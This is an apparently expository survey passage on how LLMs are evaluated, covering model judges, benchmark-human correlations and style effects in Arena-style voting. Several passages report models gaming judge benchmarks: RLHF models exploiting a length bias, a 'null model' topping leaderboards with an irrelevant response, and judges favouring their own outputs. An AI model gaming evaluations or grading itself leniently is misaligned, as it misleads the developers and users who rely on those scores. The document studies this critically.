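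The most serious failure for factuality was in mathematics. In 20 trials on ten questions, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct 14 times. It made this mistake 6 times when the prompt told it to reason step by step, and 3 times when it was given a reference solution. GPT-4 could solve some of these problems when asked directly, but the wrong answers it was judging misled it. A model judge may therefore accept a wrong answer even when it can produce the right one.

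### How AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard produce a win rate

AlpacaEval compares a model's answers to 805 fixed instructions with those of a baseline model, which is GPT-4 Turbo in the 2024 version. A judge, also built on GPT-4 Turbo, receives each pair of answers in random order and outputs a probability that the tested model's answer is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities as a percentage, so a model compared with itself would get 50%.

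AlpacaEval's developers at first made no correction for length, because human raters had shown similar biases in the data they analysed. But the score was easy to inflate by asking a model for longer answers. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against its own ordinary answers was 22.9% when it was asked to be concise and 64.3% when it was asked for as much detail as possible.

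Their correction estimates what the win rate would have been if both models' answers had been equally long. They fit a regression to the judge's past verdicts, which predicts the probability that the judge prefers model m to baseline b on instruction x:

P = logistic((θₘ − θ_b) + φ × tanh(d/s) + (ψₘ − ψ_b) × γₓ), where logistic(u) = 1 / (1 + e^(−u)).

The first term is the difference in overall strength between the two models. In the second, d is the difference in length between the answers, s is the typical size of such differences, and φ is how strongly length affects the judge's verdicts on this model. The tanh function levels off, so each extra paragraph counts for less than the one before. The third term accounts for the difficulty of the instruction. The corrected win rate is the average of P over all instructions, recalculated with the length term set to zero.

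For example, suppose the strength and difficulty terms add up to −0.2 for one instruction, and a much longer answer adds 0.8. The regression then predicts a 65% chance that the judge prefers the tested model. Without the length term, the chance falls to 45%.

With this correction, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate varied only from 41.9% to 51.6% between the concise and detailed versions. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers were just over half as long as the baseline's, rose from 15.8% to 30.2% and gained 20 places. Open models that had gone through RLHF lost the most. Dubois and colleagues say this fits the hypothesis that such models had exploited the benchmark's bias toward long answers.

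Arena-Hard uses harder prompts. In *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) grouped 200,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena into 4,000 topics. GPT-4 Turbo counted how many of seven qualities each prompt had, such as specificity, complexity and a need for technical accuracy. The researchers kept prompts with at least six, dropped topics with low average scores, and drew two prompts from each of 250 remaining topics. *WildBench* (2024) also takes its tasks from real users, and its developers consider them substantially harder than AlpacaEval's.

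The model under test answers the 500 prompts, and a judge compares each answer with one from a baseline, originally an early version of GPT-4. The judge first writes its own solution, then gives a verdict on a five-point scale from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other. It repeats each comparison with the answers in reverse order, making 1,000 verdicts per model. A Bradley–Terry model, in which strong preferences count for more than slight ones, converts the verdicts into a win rate against the baseline. The researchers then resample the verdicts at random many times and recalculate the win rate to get a margin of error.

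### Why a correlation with votes does not validate single verdicts

AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard both agree closely with Chatbot Arena, according to their developers. For AlpacaEval, the length correction raised the Spearman correlation from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models. For Arena-Hard, Li and colleagues report 98.6% in their abstract, after applying style control to both sides and using only votes on harder English prompts. Against the ordinary English ranking of 20 models, Spearman's correlation was 0.93 and Kendall's tau was 0.80, which means that 19 of the 190 pairs of models were in the opposite order.

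The result also depended on the judge. With the same prompts and models, the Spearman correlation was 0.95 with Gemini 1.5 Pro but only 0.77 with Claude 3 Opus and 0.71 with Llama 3 70B. A correlation between Arena-Hard and human votes measured with one judge and one set of models may therefore not hold if either changes.

Even a stable correlation of 0.98 only describes averages over hundreds of prompts. As the earlier example of a judge with 30% errors showed, wrong verdicts can partly cancel out and leave the ranking intact. *JudgeBench* (2024) tested individual verdicts using Arena-Hard's judging prompt. With GPT-4o as the judge, scores ranged from 51% to 75%, while guessing between two answers would give about 50%. A method that ranks models well can therefore be close to guessing on some kinds of individual comparison.

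The votes are also an imperfect measure of truth. Dubois and colleagues call Chatbot Arena a "silver standard" and note that its visitors may respond to surface features more than to factuality. A model judge that shared this bias would correlate better with the votes because of it.

Finally, the correlations come from ordinary models trained to answer questions. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) describes a "null model" that gives the same irrelevant response to every instruction. It achieved top-ranked scores on AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench, even with AlpacaEval's length control. Although no honest developer would release such a model, one who trains or selects models with a similar judge could end up exploiting the same weaknesses unintentionally, because preference optimisation searches for whatever text earns a high score.

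### Later tests of model judges

Preference-optimisation researchers kept using these benchmarks. *RainbowPO* (2024), which combines improvements from several such methods, uses AlpacaEval 2 and describes the original AlpacaEval as validated against 20,000 human annotations. Those annotations tested the evaluator, so they are only indirect evidence that people would prefer a newly trained model. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) lists the DPO paper and work from as late as 2025 among the many studies that compare every model with one fixed opponent. It is less clear how many recent preference-optimisation papers still include their own human studies.

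The broadest check on single verdicts is JUDGE-BENCH, a different project from JudgeBench. For *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) collected 20 datasets with more than 70,000 items that people had already judged. They gave 11 models the original instructions where these were available, and compared the models' judgements with people's. The table shows some of the results, with kappa for categorical judgements and Spearman's rho for graded scores. The last column shows how well a single person matched the combined human judgement.

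| Dataset and what people judged | Measure | GPT-4o | Single person |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA: whether a sentence is grammatically acceptable | kappa | 0.34 | not estimated |
| QAGS: whether a summary is consistent with its source | kappa | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| LLMBar: instruction following, ordinary cases | kappa | 0.84 | not estimated |
| LLMBar: instruction following, adversarial cases | kappa | 0.58 | not estimated |
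| NewsRoom: quality of news summaries | rho | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Topical Chat: quality of conversational replies | rho | 0.26 | 0.56 |
| Medical-safety: safety in medical conversations | kappa | 0.01 | not estimated |

GPT-4o was nearly as good as a single person at checking summaries against their sources. It did much worse on conversational replies, where individual people also agreed less with the group. On grammatical acceptability, the closest measure to fluency in the table, the smaller Mixtral 8x7B scored 0.55, well above GPT-4o. No model was best on every quality, and Bavaresco and colleagues question the common practice of using one model to judge everything.

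They also found that, on graded scores, every model agreed more closely with non-experts than with experts. They speculate that non-experts and models may both rely on surface features. The models also agreed with people less on machine-generated text, the kind they judge in preference benchmarks, than on human-written text. These models date from 2024, and stronger ones may do better.

In a study published in March 2026, Don-Yehiya and colleagues compared 22 models on the 750 prompts of a newer version of Arena-Hard. Each model took a turn as the anchor, the fixed opponent for all the others, and judges also compared every possible pair. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the single-anchor rankings had an average Kendall's tau of 0.90 with the ranking from full pairwise judging, but only 0.48 with Chatbot Arena's human ranking.

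The anchor rankings ordered about 5% of pairs differently from full pairwise judging, and 26% differently from people. Full pairwise judging must therefore have disagreed with people on at least roughly a fifth of pairs, so its tau with the human ranking is at most about 0.6. Using a single anchor therefore cannot explain most of the disagreement with people. It could come from the judge's preferences, or from the benchmark's prompts, which are mainly hard technical questions and creative writing, while Arena visitors ask about anything.

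The choice of anchor still affects how closely the benchmark matches the human ranking. The worst choice was o3, the strongest model, which gave a tau of 0.32. It beat all the others on about 500 of the 750 prompts, and prompts on which every other model loses don't help rank those models. Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend using a mediocre model instead. They also calculate that detecting a 55% to 45% edge between two models takes 617 prompts on which the models' results against the anchor differ. Since the results differ on only 45% to 61% of prompts, the benchmark would need about 1,000 to 1,400 prompts.

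Some developers now use rubrics, which are lists of yes-or-no criteria, partly in the hope of making judges more objective. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (April 2026), Pombal, Rei and Martins tested whether rubrics do this, using criteria that a program can check, such as whether an answer avoids commas or whether code passes a test. They measured how often a judge wrongly passed an output, then divided the rate for the judge's own outputs by the rate for unrelated models' outputs. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

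On the coding tests, GPT-5 was right 97% of the time, but its ratio was 20. A ratio that large is easier to reach when errors are rare, and most of the other judges had ratios between 1 and 2. On the instruction-following tests, 11 of 12 judges had a ratio above 1, though the difference was statistically significant for only two. Self-preference was considerably stronger when judges compared two answers directly, as they do in AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard.

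Pombal and colleagues also used HealthBench, which scores medical conversations against nearly 49,000 criteria, many of them subjective. The bias shifted models' scores on it by up to 10 points, and GPT-5 overrated itself by about 4 points. The reference was the majority vote of five of the judges, so these figures measure how far judges differ from a panel, not from doctors. Half of the 12 judges showed no self-preference on this measure, but the panel included a model from every judge's family, which tends to hide self-preference. On the instruction-following tests, where a program supplied the right answers, a panel of five judges reduced the bias but did not eliminate it.

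*DSArena* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, November 2026) compared model judges with people who had brought their own problems. Users uploaded data, received two full analyses from anonymous models and chose one. The 779 users cast 2,038 votes on 12 models, and three recent model judges evaluated 500 of the same pairs. GPT-5.6 Luna agreed with the human vote 66.2% of the time, MiMo V2.6 Pro 66.6% and Claude Sonnet 5.5 67.2%. These rates are close to GPT-4's agreement on the DPO summaries in 2023, even though the newer judges are much stronger, but the tasks are too different for a firm comparison. Each pair also received only one vote, so we can't tell how often two users would have agreed.

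The judges' rankings of the 12 models correlated with the human ranking, with Spearman's rho between 0.46 and 0.64. Some of the gap is probably noise, because 500 comparisons leave fewer than eight for each pair of models. But people and judges also differed consistently. People chose the report with more figures 70% of the time, compared with an average of 57% for the judges. The judges more often chose analyses that had used more tools and produced more files.

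In 37 cases, the judges agreed that one report had better figures and the other was more correct. The judges picked the more correct report in 68% to 78% of these cases, and users picked it in 41%. Sun and colleagues infer that people give more weight to clear presentation and judges to statistical rigour. However, the judges supplied the label "more correct", and 41% of 37 cases is within sampling error of an even split. If the judges were right about correctness, their disagreement with users partly counts in their favour, and training them to match users' votes more closely would make them worse at detecting errors.

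## The Llama 2 study of 160 benchmarks and human preferences

Developers design model judges to reproduce human verdicts, so some agreement with people is expected. Agreement is more surprising for ordinary tests with answer keys, such as MMLU, but Schaeffer, Koura and colleagues (2025) argue in *Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models* that these tests also predict which models people like. They report that most benchmarks correlate strongly with human preferences, and that regressions on benchmark scores predict those preferences accurately. Their human data are extensive but cover only four models.

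### Four models, 55 human scores and 160 benchmark scores

Meta's Llama 2 chat models came in four sizes: 7, 13, 34 and 70 billion parameters. Meta trained all four on 2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), then applied supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Schaeffer and colleagues, most of whom worked at Meta, chose a single model family to keep differences other than size small.

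Paid annotators compared each Llama model only with GPT-3.5. The single-turn prompts included questions about the height of mountains, requests for minestrone recipes and requests to make a sentence friendlier. For the multi-turn samples, other people held conversations of 3 to 15 turns with every model. In all, 2,104 annotators judged 11,291 single-turn and 2,081 multi-turn samples, and at least three people rated each comparison. The scale ran from 1 (strong preference for the Llama model) to 7 (strong preference for GPT-3.5). The researchers averaged these ratings by type of request, which gave 55 human scores per model.

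Each score shows how much people liked a model's answers to one type of prompt, relative to GPT-3.5's. It doesn't rate factuality, helpfulness and fluency separately. "Factual questions" is one of the prompt types, so a model could score well on it by giving true answers, fuller answers or both.

The 160 benchmark scores come from fewer than 30 benchmarks. MMLU alone supplies 57, one for each subject, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, supplies four because the researchers scored it in four ways. They then correlated every benchmark score with every human score, which produced 8,800 correlations, each based on four data points.

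### Which benchmarks tracked preferences

For every broad area of human evaluation, the average benchmark score correlated highly with the average human score. Among individual benchmarks, the highest average correlations included those for

- several MMLU subjects, such as nutrition, sociology and college computer science
- Natural Questions and TriviaQA, which ask for short factual answers
- HellaSwag, PIQA and CommonSenseQA, which test everyday knowledge
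- RACE, QuAC and DROP, which test reading comprehension.

A small test called Resisting Correction came second overall. Schaeffer and colleagues find this plausible because the test measures whether a model follows an instruction that goes against what it would otherwise tend to do, and users want models to follow such instructions.

Other benchmarks had weak correlations or none. They included OpenBookQA; ETHOS, which tests hate speech detection; most of SciBench's university science problems; and most of Inverse Scaling, a collection of tasks on which larger models were expected to do worse.

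Human preferences on prompts about safety, and on prompts meant to provoke dishonest or harmful answers, were also exceptions. They correlated negatively with most benchmarks, so as models scored higher, people liked their answers to these prompts less, compared with GPT-3.5's. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that more capable models may break rules against such answers more easily, or that safety benchmarks may not be very good. The second explanation seems incomplete, because most of the 160 benchmarks have nothing to do with safety. The negative correlation for dishonesty would matter most for factuality, but the annotators gave only preferences, so it doesn't show that the larger models lied more.

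Human preferences on open question answering and on language assistance (grammar, spelling and word choice) were uncorrelated with most benchmarks. The researchers were surprised by the result for open question answering because their benchmarks included OpenBookQA. But OpenBookQA consists of multiple-choice school science questions, and answering those is quite different from writing a free-form answer to a user.

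### Predicting the fourth model from the other three

Schaeffer and colleagues also tried to predict human scores for a model that the regression had not seen. For each type of request, they fit a linear regression,

human score = w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₖxₖ,

where each x is a model's score on one benchmark and k is about 150. They chose the weights using three of the Llama models, predicted the human score of the fourth, and repeated this with each model left out in turn.

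Three models can't determine 150 weights, because infinitely many sets of weights fit three points exactly. The standard solution is the set with the smallest weights overall, and such fits sometimes predict new cases well. Here they probably work by interpolation. If the 34-billion-parameter model falls between the 13-billion and 70-billion models on most benchmarks, the regression will usually place its human score between theirs.

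Most of the predictions were close to the true scores in the researchers' plots, but the text gives no error figure, and the plots combine many types of request. If all four Llama models do well against GPT-3.5 at brainstorming and badly at code, someone could ignore the benchmarks, guess that the missing model will match the average of the other three on each type of request, and still get close to most of the true scores. The regression would have to beat that guess to show that benchmarks help, and Schaeffer and colleagues don't report such a comparison.

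They do caution that the results may not carry over well to other models, because they studied only a few models and assumed linearity. They also decline to draw strong conclusions about which benchmarks matter most, and suggest that data on more models could make the predictions much better. These cautions are well founded, but the abstract is less guarded, calling benchmarks "surprisingly reliable predictors of human preferences".

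### How much four models can show

Student (1908), in *Probable Error of a Correlation Coefficient*, studied correlations in very small samples. He divided the heights and middle-finger lengths of 3,000 criminals into 750 samples of four. To remove any true relation, he paired the heights in one sample with the finger lengths in the next. The resulting correlations were spread almost evenly from −1 to 1. Of the 745 he could calculate, 118 were above about 0.825 or below about −0.825, compared with the 130 expected from a perfectly even spread.

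Student guessed that for samples of n with no true relation, the probability of a correlation r is proportional to

(1 − r²)^((n − 4)/2).

With n = 4 the exponent is zero, so every value of r is equally likely. In 1915 Fisher, in *Frequency Distribution of the Values of the Correlation Coefficient in Samples*, derived the exact distribution for normally distributed data and confirmed the formula. It gives these chances of a strong correlation where none exists:

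| Number of models | Chance of a correlation beyond 0.8 in either direction | Correlation needed for significance at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20% | 0.95 |
| 6 | 5.6% | 0.81 |
| 8 | 1.7% | 0.71 |
| 10 | 0.5% | 0.63 |

Rank correlations are even less informative with four models. Four models can be ranked in only 24 ways, so two unrelated measures will produce identical or exactly opposite rankings one time in 12, and even a perfect correlation can't reach significance at the 5% level in a two-sided test. With ten models, a correlation of about 0.65 is enough to reach that level, as *RSI Arena* (2026) notes for its own comparison. Perlitz and colleagues recommend using at least ten models when comparing benchmarks, and *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) follows their advice.

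Schaeffer and colleagues found that every human score correlated, positively or negatively, with at least some benchmarks, and they call this promising. But about 32 of the 160 benchmarks would be expected to correlate beyond ±0.8 with any given human score by chance alone.

Small samples can also hide a real correlation. When Student left the pairs intact in the same 750 samples, the true correlation was 0.66, but about one in seven sample correlations was zero or negative. The exceptions in the Llama study, such as open question answering, are therefore about as uncertain as the strong correlations.

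Chance is still not a good explanation for the overall pattern, because the four Llama models are not a random sample and each human score averages many ratings. If most of the 55 human scores rise with most of the benchmarks, the most likely reason is that larger Llama 2 models were better at most things. But then the 160 benchmarks provide much less evidence than 160 independent tests would. Any two measures that improve with model size will correlate across these models, even if they have nothing else in common. The number of parameters might predict people's preferences as well as the benchmarks do.

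A better test would compare models of the same size that had been trained differently. InstructGPT provides such a comparison. Preference training made people like GPT-3's answers much more but lowered its scores on DROP and, at first, HellaSwag, two of the benchmarks that tracked preferences best in the Llama study. The two results are compatible because the Llama study mainly varied model size, while InstructGPT varied training. The Llama correlations therefore offer little guidance to a developer choosing between two training methods.

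The small number of models also explains why Schaeffer and colleagues found three independent patterns in the table of 8,800 Pearson correlations. They used singular value decomposition, which finds how many such patterns are needed to reproduce a table of numbers. They interpreted the three patterns as underlying dimensions of performance, including a dominant general ability and subtler ones related to safety and specialised knowledge.

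Schaeffer and colleagues could not have found more than three dimensions in the Pearson correlations, because they compared only four models. A Pearson correlation depends only on how far each model's score is from the average. These four differences must add up to zero, so any three of them determine the fourth. Each benchmark and each human score can therefore vary in only three independent ways. Schaeffer and colleagues put the maximum at four, which makes three look like a finding rather than the limit. The same limit applies to Spearman correlations, which also gave three. It does not apply to Kendall's tau, which compares the six possible pairs of models and gave four. The relative strength of the dimensions is still informative, and the strongest one fits the idea that most scores rise with model size.

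### Wide and narrow gaps in quality

Adding models solves only part of the problem, because a correlation also depends on how much the models differ. Suppose that a benchmark and a human rating both measure the same underlying quality, each with its own independent error, and that both errors have a standard deviation of 1. If quality has standard deviation s across the models, the expected correlation is about

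s² / (s² + 1).

This is 0.9 for a set of models that ranges from poor to excellent (s = 3) and 0.2 for a set of similar models (s = 0.5), even though the benchmark is equally accurate in both cases.

In real data the relation can reverse. *BenchScope* (2026) compares the scores of 188 models from a public leaderboard on two automatic tests, MATH for competition mathematics and MuSR for reasoning about long stories. Across a wide range of model sizes, the scores correlate at about 0.5, because larger models generally do better on both tests. Among the 111 models with 14 to 35 billion parameters, the correlation is −0.68. Someone who used the overall correlation to choose a model in that size range would expect one that is good at one test to be good at the other, when the opposite is more likely.

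Later comparisons with human votes cover more than one family of models, and some still find high correlations. In *Estonian Native Large Language Model Benchmark* (2025), people compared answers from models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Gemma 2. Their ratings had a Pearson correlation of 0.86 with scores on an exam benchmark and 0.80 with scores on a word-definition benchmark. These were the highest correlations among several benchmarks, so they probably overstate somewhat how well benchmarks match human ratings. *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025) reports Spearman correlations above 0.80 between average scores on Basque benchmarks and human votes on the content and language of Basque answers. Spanish benchmarks had no correlation with the votes on average, and some English and Spanish ones had large negative correlations, because models that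 improved in Basque tended to get worse in other languages. A general ability that raises every score, as in the Llama study, would not produce that pattern.

Published correlations also tend to weaken when somebody repeats the comparison. *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges* (2025) compared benchmarks with the style-controlled Chatbot Arena ranking of 23 models. Every benchmark of this type, including AlpacaEval, had a lower correlation than its developers reported at release.

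A study from November 2026 separates easy comparisons from hard ones. Loem, Imajo and colleagues (2026), in *Khmer PFGen-Bench*, scored answers to 50 questions in Khmer, the official language of Cambodia, without using a model judge. They collected 18,274 reference answers from models in nine families and gave each new answer three scores, named after qualities close to the ones people care about:

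- Fluency measures how often the answer's short runs of characters appear in the references.
- Truthfulness measures how much of the answer consists of three-character runs that appear in at least 2% of the references.
- Helpfulness checks for keywords that a correct answer should contain.

The final score is the average of the three. Only the keywords come from a person's idea of a correct answer. Loem and colleagues acknowledge that the truthfulness score does not verify facts, so a falsehood that appeared in many references would raise it.

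To test the benchmark, a native speaker rated six models' answers to 40 questions, 240 answers in all, and ranked the six answers to each question. Four were frontier models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, and two were small models with 8 and 9 billion parameters. The rater did not see the models' names or the benchmark scores. The table shows how often the benchmark and the rater put two answers in the same order, excluding pairs the rater tied.

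| Pairs of answers | Agreement with the rater |
|---|---|
| All pairs | 87.9% |
| Frontier model and small model | 97.4% |
| Two frontier models | 59.8% |

Guessing would give 50%, so the benchmark was not much better than chance at ranking answers from two strong models, though it almost always ranked a much weaker model's answer correctly. The overall figure obscures this difference because it mostly reflects the easy pairs. Six models make 15 pairs per question, and eight of those pair a frontier model with a small one. Without ties, overall agreement could not have exceeded about 83%, so the rater must have scored many of the frontier answers as ties, which gave the easy pairs even more weight.

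Ranking whole models also hides it. On the rated answers, the benchmark's ranking of the six models had a Spearman correlation of 0.94 with the rater's. But a benchmark that always put the two small models last and otherwise ordered the models at random would average 0.69, and would reach 0.94 about one time in ten.

The only human rater was one of the paper's authors, who had also written the questions, the model answers and the keyword rules. The benchmark therefore reflected the rater's own view of what a good answer contains, which could have raised the agreement. With only one rater, the study also can't show whether the 59.8% reflects a weak benchmark or answers from frontier models so similar that a second native speaker would have disagreed with the first just as often.

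## Votes on Chatbot Arena and Compar:IA

The Khmer benchmark depended on one rater's idea of a good answer. Public voting sites collect millions of votes, but nobody tells voters what to look for or checks that they read both answers. The best known is Arena, which launched as Chatbot Arena in 2023 and was later called LMArena. The French government runs a similar site, Compar:IA, and a study of its votes tests how much an answer's formatting affects the ranking.

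### From a question to a rating

A visitor to Arena types a question, compares the answers of two unnamed models and can ask the same pair follow-up questions before voting. After each vote the site picks new models for the next question, according to Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*. Under the rules in Arena's *FAQ*, a vote counts towards the ratings only if the models' names were still hidden when the visitor voted.

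Arena discards some votes, including those where an answer revealed which model wrote it. Since September 2025 it has also removed votes from people whose choices look arbitrary, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*. It fits a Bradley–Terry model to the remaining votes. New and leading models can appear in more comparisons than others, so Arena weights the votes to stop this from biasing the ratings. A public model needs at least 1,000 votes to enter the leaderboard, according to the policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*.

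Some votes now come from people who had not asked for a comparison. In March 2026 Arena began turning 10% of chats with one model into comparisons between two randomly chosen models, and in May it started counting those votes. The voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model used earlier in the chat. Arena added a term for each bias to its Bradley–Terry model.

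By November 22, 2026, Arena (2026) had rated 427 models on its text leaderboard from 9,241,799 votes.

### What a few rating points are worth

The table shows some of the leading models for the week of November 23 to 29. The margins of error come from *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary by the Chinese technology site IT之家. The last column is calculated from the gap in ratings using the Bradley–Terry formula.

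| Rank | Model | Rating | Votes | Expected win rate of Gemini 4 Carbon against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 1,527 ± 10 | 4,255 | – |
| 2 | Gemini 4 Argon | 1,520 ± 5 | 28,856 | 51.0% |
| 5 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 1,507 ± 6 | 18,959 | 52.9% |
| 10 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 1,501 ± 4 | 64,030 | 53.7% |
| 27 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 1,483 ± 8 | 7,378 | 56.3% |

So voters should prefer the top model to the tenth in about 54% of comparisons, and to the 27th in about 56%. Even Granite 4.1 8B, a small model rated 1,305, should win about 22% of its comparisons with the top model.

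The order of the top two is also uncertain. If the leader's true win rate against the second model is 51%, establishing its lead by the 1.96-standard-error rule would take about 9,500 direct votes between them. Arena therefore gives each model a range of ranks. A model's best possible rank is one more than the number of other models whose lowest plausible rating is above its highest. Its worst possible rank is one more than the number of other models whose highest plausible rating is above its lowest. By this rule, Gemini 4 Carbon is between first and fourth, and Claude Fable 5.2, which is eighth at 1,502 ± 8, could be as high as third.

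With gaps this small, even a mild preference for some feature of presentation could reorder the top of the leaderboard.

### Adjusting for length and formatting

In LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang asked why GPT-4o mini ranked so high on the site and Claude so low. They adapted the length correction from AlpacaEval to human votes. The starting point is the Bradley–Terry formula, rewritten in terms of log-odds, which are the natural logarithm of A's chance of winning divided by B's:

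log-odds = (a − b) × ln(10)/400.

Style control adds a term for each feature of presentation:

log-odds = (a − b) × ln(10)/400 + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + …

Each z is the difference between the two answers in one feature, such as length or the number of headings, measured in standard deviations. Each γ is the change in the log-odds of winning that goes with a difference of one standard deviation. A program estimates the ratings and the γs together from the votes. It can separate the effect of length from the ratings because each model's answers vary in length. If models tend to win more often than usual when their answers are longer than usual relative to the opponent's, length gets a positive γ. The ratings then predict how often each model would win if both answers had the same length and formatting.

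Suppose A beats B in 60% of votes, and A's answers are always one standard deviation longer. The log-odds are ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.405, which corresponds to a lead of 70 points. If γ for length is 0.2, removing the length term lowers the log-odds to 0.205. A's lead then falls to 36 points and its expected win rate falls to 55%.

Applying style control to real votes changed the ranking. Arena found that length had the largest effect and that markdown formatting (headings, lists and bold text) was secondary. Style control is now the default on Arena's text leaderboard, but not for search answers, where style has different effects.

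### Bold text and varied vocabulary in French answers

Compar:IA opened to the public in October 2024. Its users also compare two anonymous answers, mostly in French, and can continue the conversation before they vote. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analysed 137,293 French votes in which the user picked a winner. Zilinskas works for Compar:IA. The researchers reconstructed the text each user could see when voting, because about 11% of the conversations continued after the vote.

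They counted formatting features and measured length, readability, sentence structure and variety of vocabulary. For vocabulary they mainly used the moving-average type-token ratio (MATTR), which is the number of different words in each run of 50 words, divided by 50 and averaged over all the runs. Unlike a simple count of different words, it hardly depends on the length of the answer.

The table shows how much higher a model's odds of winning were when its answer had one standard deviation more of a feature than its opponent's. All the estimates control for which models wrote the answers.

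| Feature | Feature on its own | With other formatting | With length and language too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | 27.0% | 19.0% | 11.0% |
| Headings | 22.3% | 9.1% | 6.8% |
| Lists | 16.8% | 6.6% | 1.7% |
| Emoji | 8.8% | 3.5% | 3.3% |
| Code blocks | 4.8% | 0.8% | 2.4% |

The estimates for the more common features shrink from left to right because those features tend to occur together. A long answer usually has more lists and more bold text, so when lists are analyzed alone, their estimate includes some of the appeal of length. For this reason, Zilinskas and colleagues don't treat any one estimate as the separate effect of that feature. The estimates for bold text and vocabulary variety changed least when they varied the analysis. An increase of one standard deviation in vocabulary variety was associated with 16.8% higher odds, after accounting for everything else they measured.

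For two evenly matched models, 19% higher odds raise the chance of winning from 50% to 54%, equivalent to about 30 rating points. That is slightly more than the gap between first and tenth place on Arena, although Arena and Compar:IA have different voters and models.

Presentation was of little help in predicting individual votes. The formatting analysis predicted the winner in 63.5% of the comparisons it had been fitted to, and the full analysis, which added length and language, did so in 64.2%. But accounting for presentation changed the ranking of models a lot. Adjusting for formatting alone moved Mistral Large 2512 from 3rd to 24th among 116 models, and GPT-5.3 from 45th to 27th. Adjusting for length and language as well moved 36 models by at least ten ranks. The open-weight model gpt-oss-120b fell 48 places, and GPT-5.3 rose 43.

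The result also depends on which adjustment a site applies. On Compar:IA's live leaderboard in July 2026, turning on style control moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to first. The live site uses more votes and a different selection of them, so the two rankings are not directly comparable.

### Short and longer conversations

Formatting mattered less in longer conversations. In the 89% of comparisons where users voted after one question, one standard deviation more bold text was associated with 30.1% higher odds of winning, compared with 7.4% in longer conversations. Adjusting for length and language reduced these figures to 15.8% and 3.1%. The association with vocabulary variety did not change significantly (16.2% to 13.7%).

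Zilinskas and colleagues suggest that bold text and headings help voters navigate an answer when they know little else about the models. After several turns, voters have also seen how each model follows instructions and responds to corrections. This is plausible, but users decide whether to continue, and those who do may have harder problems or may read more carefully from the start. Either could produce the same pattern.

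### Do adjusted ratings agree better with benchmarks?

If formatting misleads voters, removing its influence should bring the ranking closer to measures of ability that don't depend on votes. The researchers tested this with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and six individual benchmarks. The table shows Spearman correlations between each benchmark and three versions of the Compar:IA ranking.

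| Benchmark | Models | Raw | Adjusted for formatting | Adjusted for formatting, length and language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 38 | 0.717 | 0.703 | 0.635 |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 32 | 0.753 | 0.741 | 0.664 |
| LiveBench (mixed tasks) | 17 | 0.419 | 0.277 | 0.358 |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 13 | 0.699 | 0.655 | 0.534 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 12 | 0.413 | 0.399 | 0.336 |
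| ARC-AGI-2 (visual puzzles) | 10 | 0.537 | 0.488 | 0.303 |
| Aider Polyglot (programming) | 10 | 0.382 | 0.345 | 0.539 |

Adjusting for formatting lowered all seven correlations, but the changes are small and all seven intervals include zero. For the Epoch index, the change was −0.014, with a 95% interval from −0.079 to 0.054. The seven results are not independent, because they come from the same votes and some of the same models.

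The 38 models matched to the Epoch index did not include GPT-5.3 or Mistral Medium 2508, which fell from 2nd to 28th on the live site. The comparison therefore can't show whether the largest changes in rank were improvements.

It also can't show which ranking is closer to what users need. Most of these benchmarks score only whether the final answer is correct or the code works, not whether the explanation is clear. If bold text makes an explanation easier to follow, adjusting for it could make a ranking a worse guide to helpfulness without changing its correlation with FrontierMath. None of the seven benchmarks measures the share of false claims in ordinary answers, so a correlation of 0.717 is evidence that voters tend to like capable models, but only indirect evidence about factuality.

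### Whether formatting misleads voters or helps them

Two explanations fit these results. Voters may prefer answers that look organised, whatever they contain, in which case style control removes a bias. Alternatively, better models may write better-organised answers that readers find more useful, in which case style control removes part of what made the models good.

There is some support for both. Models that used more bold text, lists and headings had higher ratings (Pearson correlation 0.60), but either a bias towards formatting or a real link between formatting and quality would produce that. Greater length was associated with 44.6% higher odds of being preferred among shorter answers, but only 6.3% among longer ones. This is easier to explain if the extra words often supply something that was missing than if voters simply like long text. However, in *Style Over Substance* (2025), Wu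 and Aji gave raters deliberately flawed answers, and those with factual errors were rated higher than those that were too short or had grammatical errors. Raters who judge this way would reward a well-written answer even if it were false.

Arena's adjustment for sentiment has the same problem, and Arena acknowledges that a positive tone may accompany better answers. Collecting more votes of the same kind can't solve this problem, because the models produce the content and formatting together.

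Zilinskas and colleagues propose an experiment to separate the effect of formatting from that of the content that usually accompanies it. A site would randomly add or remove bold text and headings in the same answer, leaving the words unchanged. If the formatted version won more often against the same opponents, the markup itself would be changing votes. Otherwise, the association in the existing votes would have to come from the content. They also predict that the effect would be larger after one question than in a longer conversation, if voters use formatting to find their way around.

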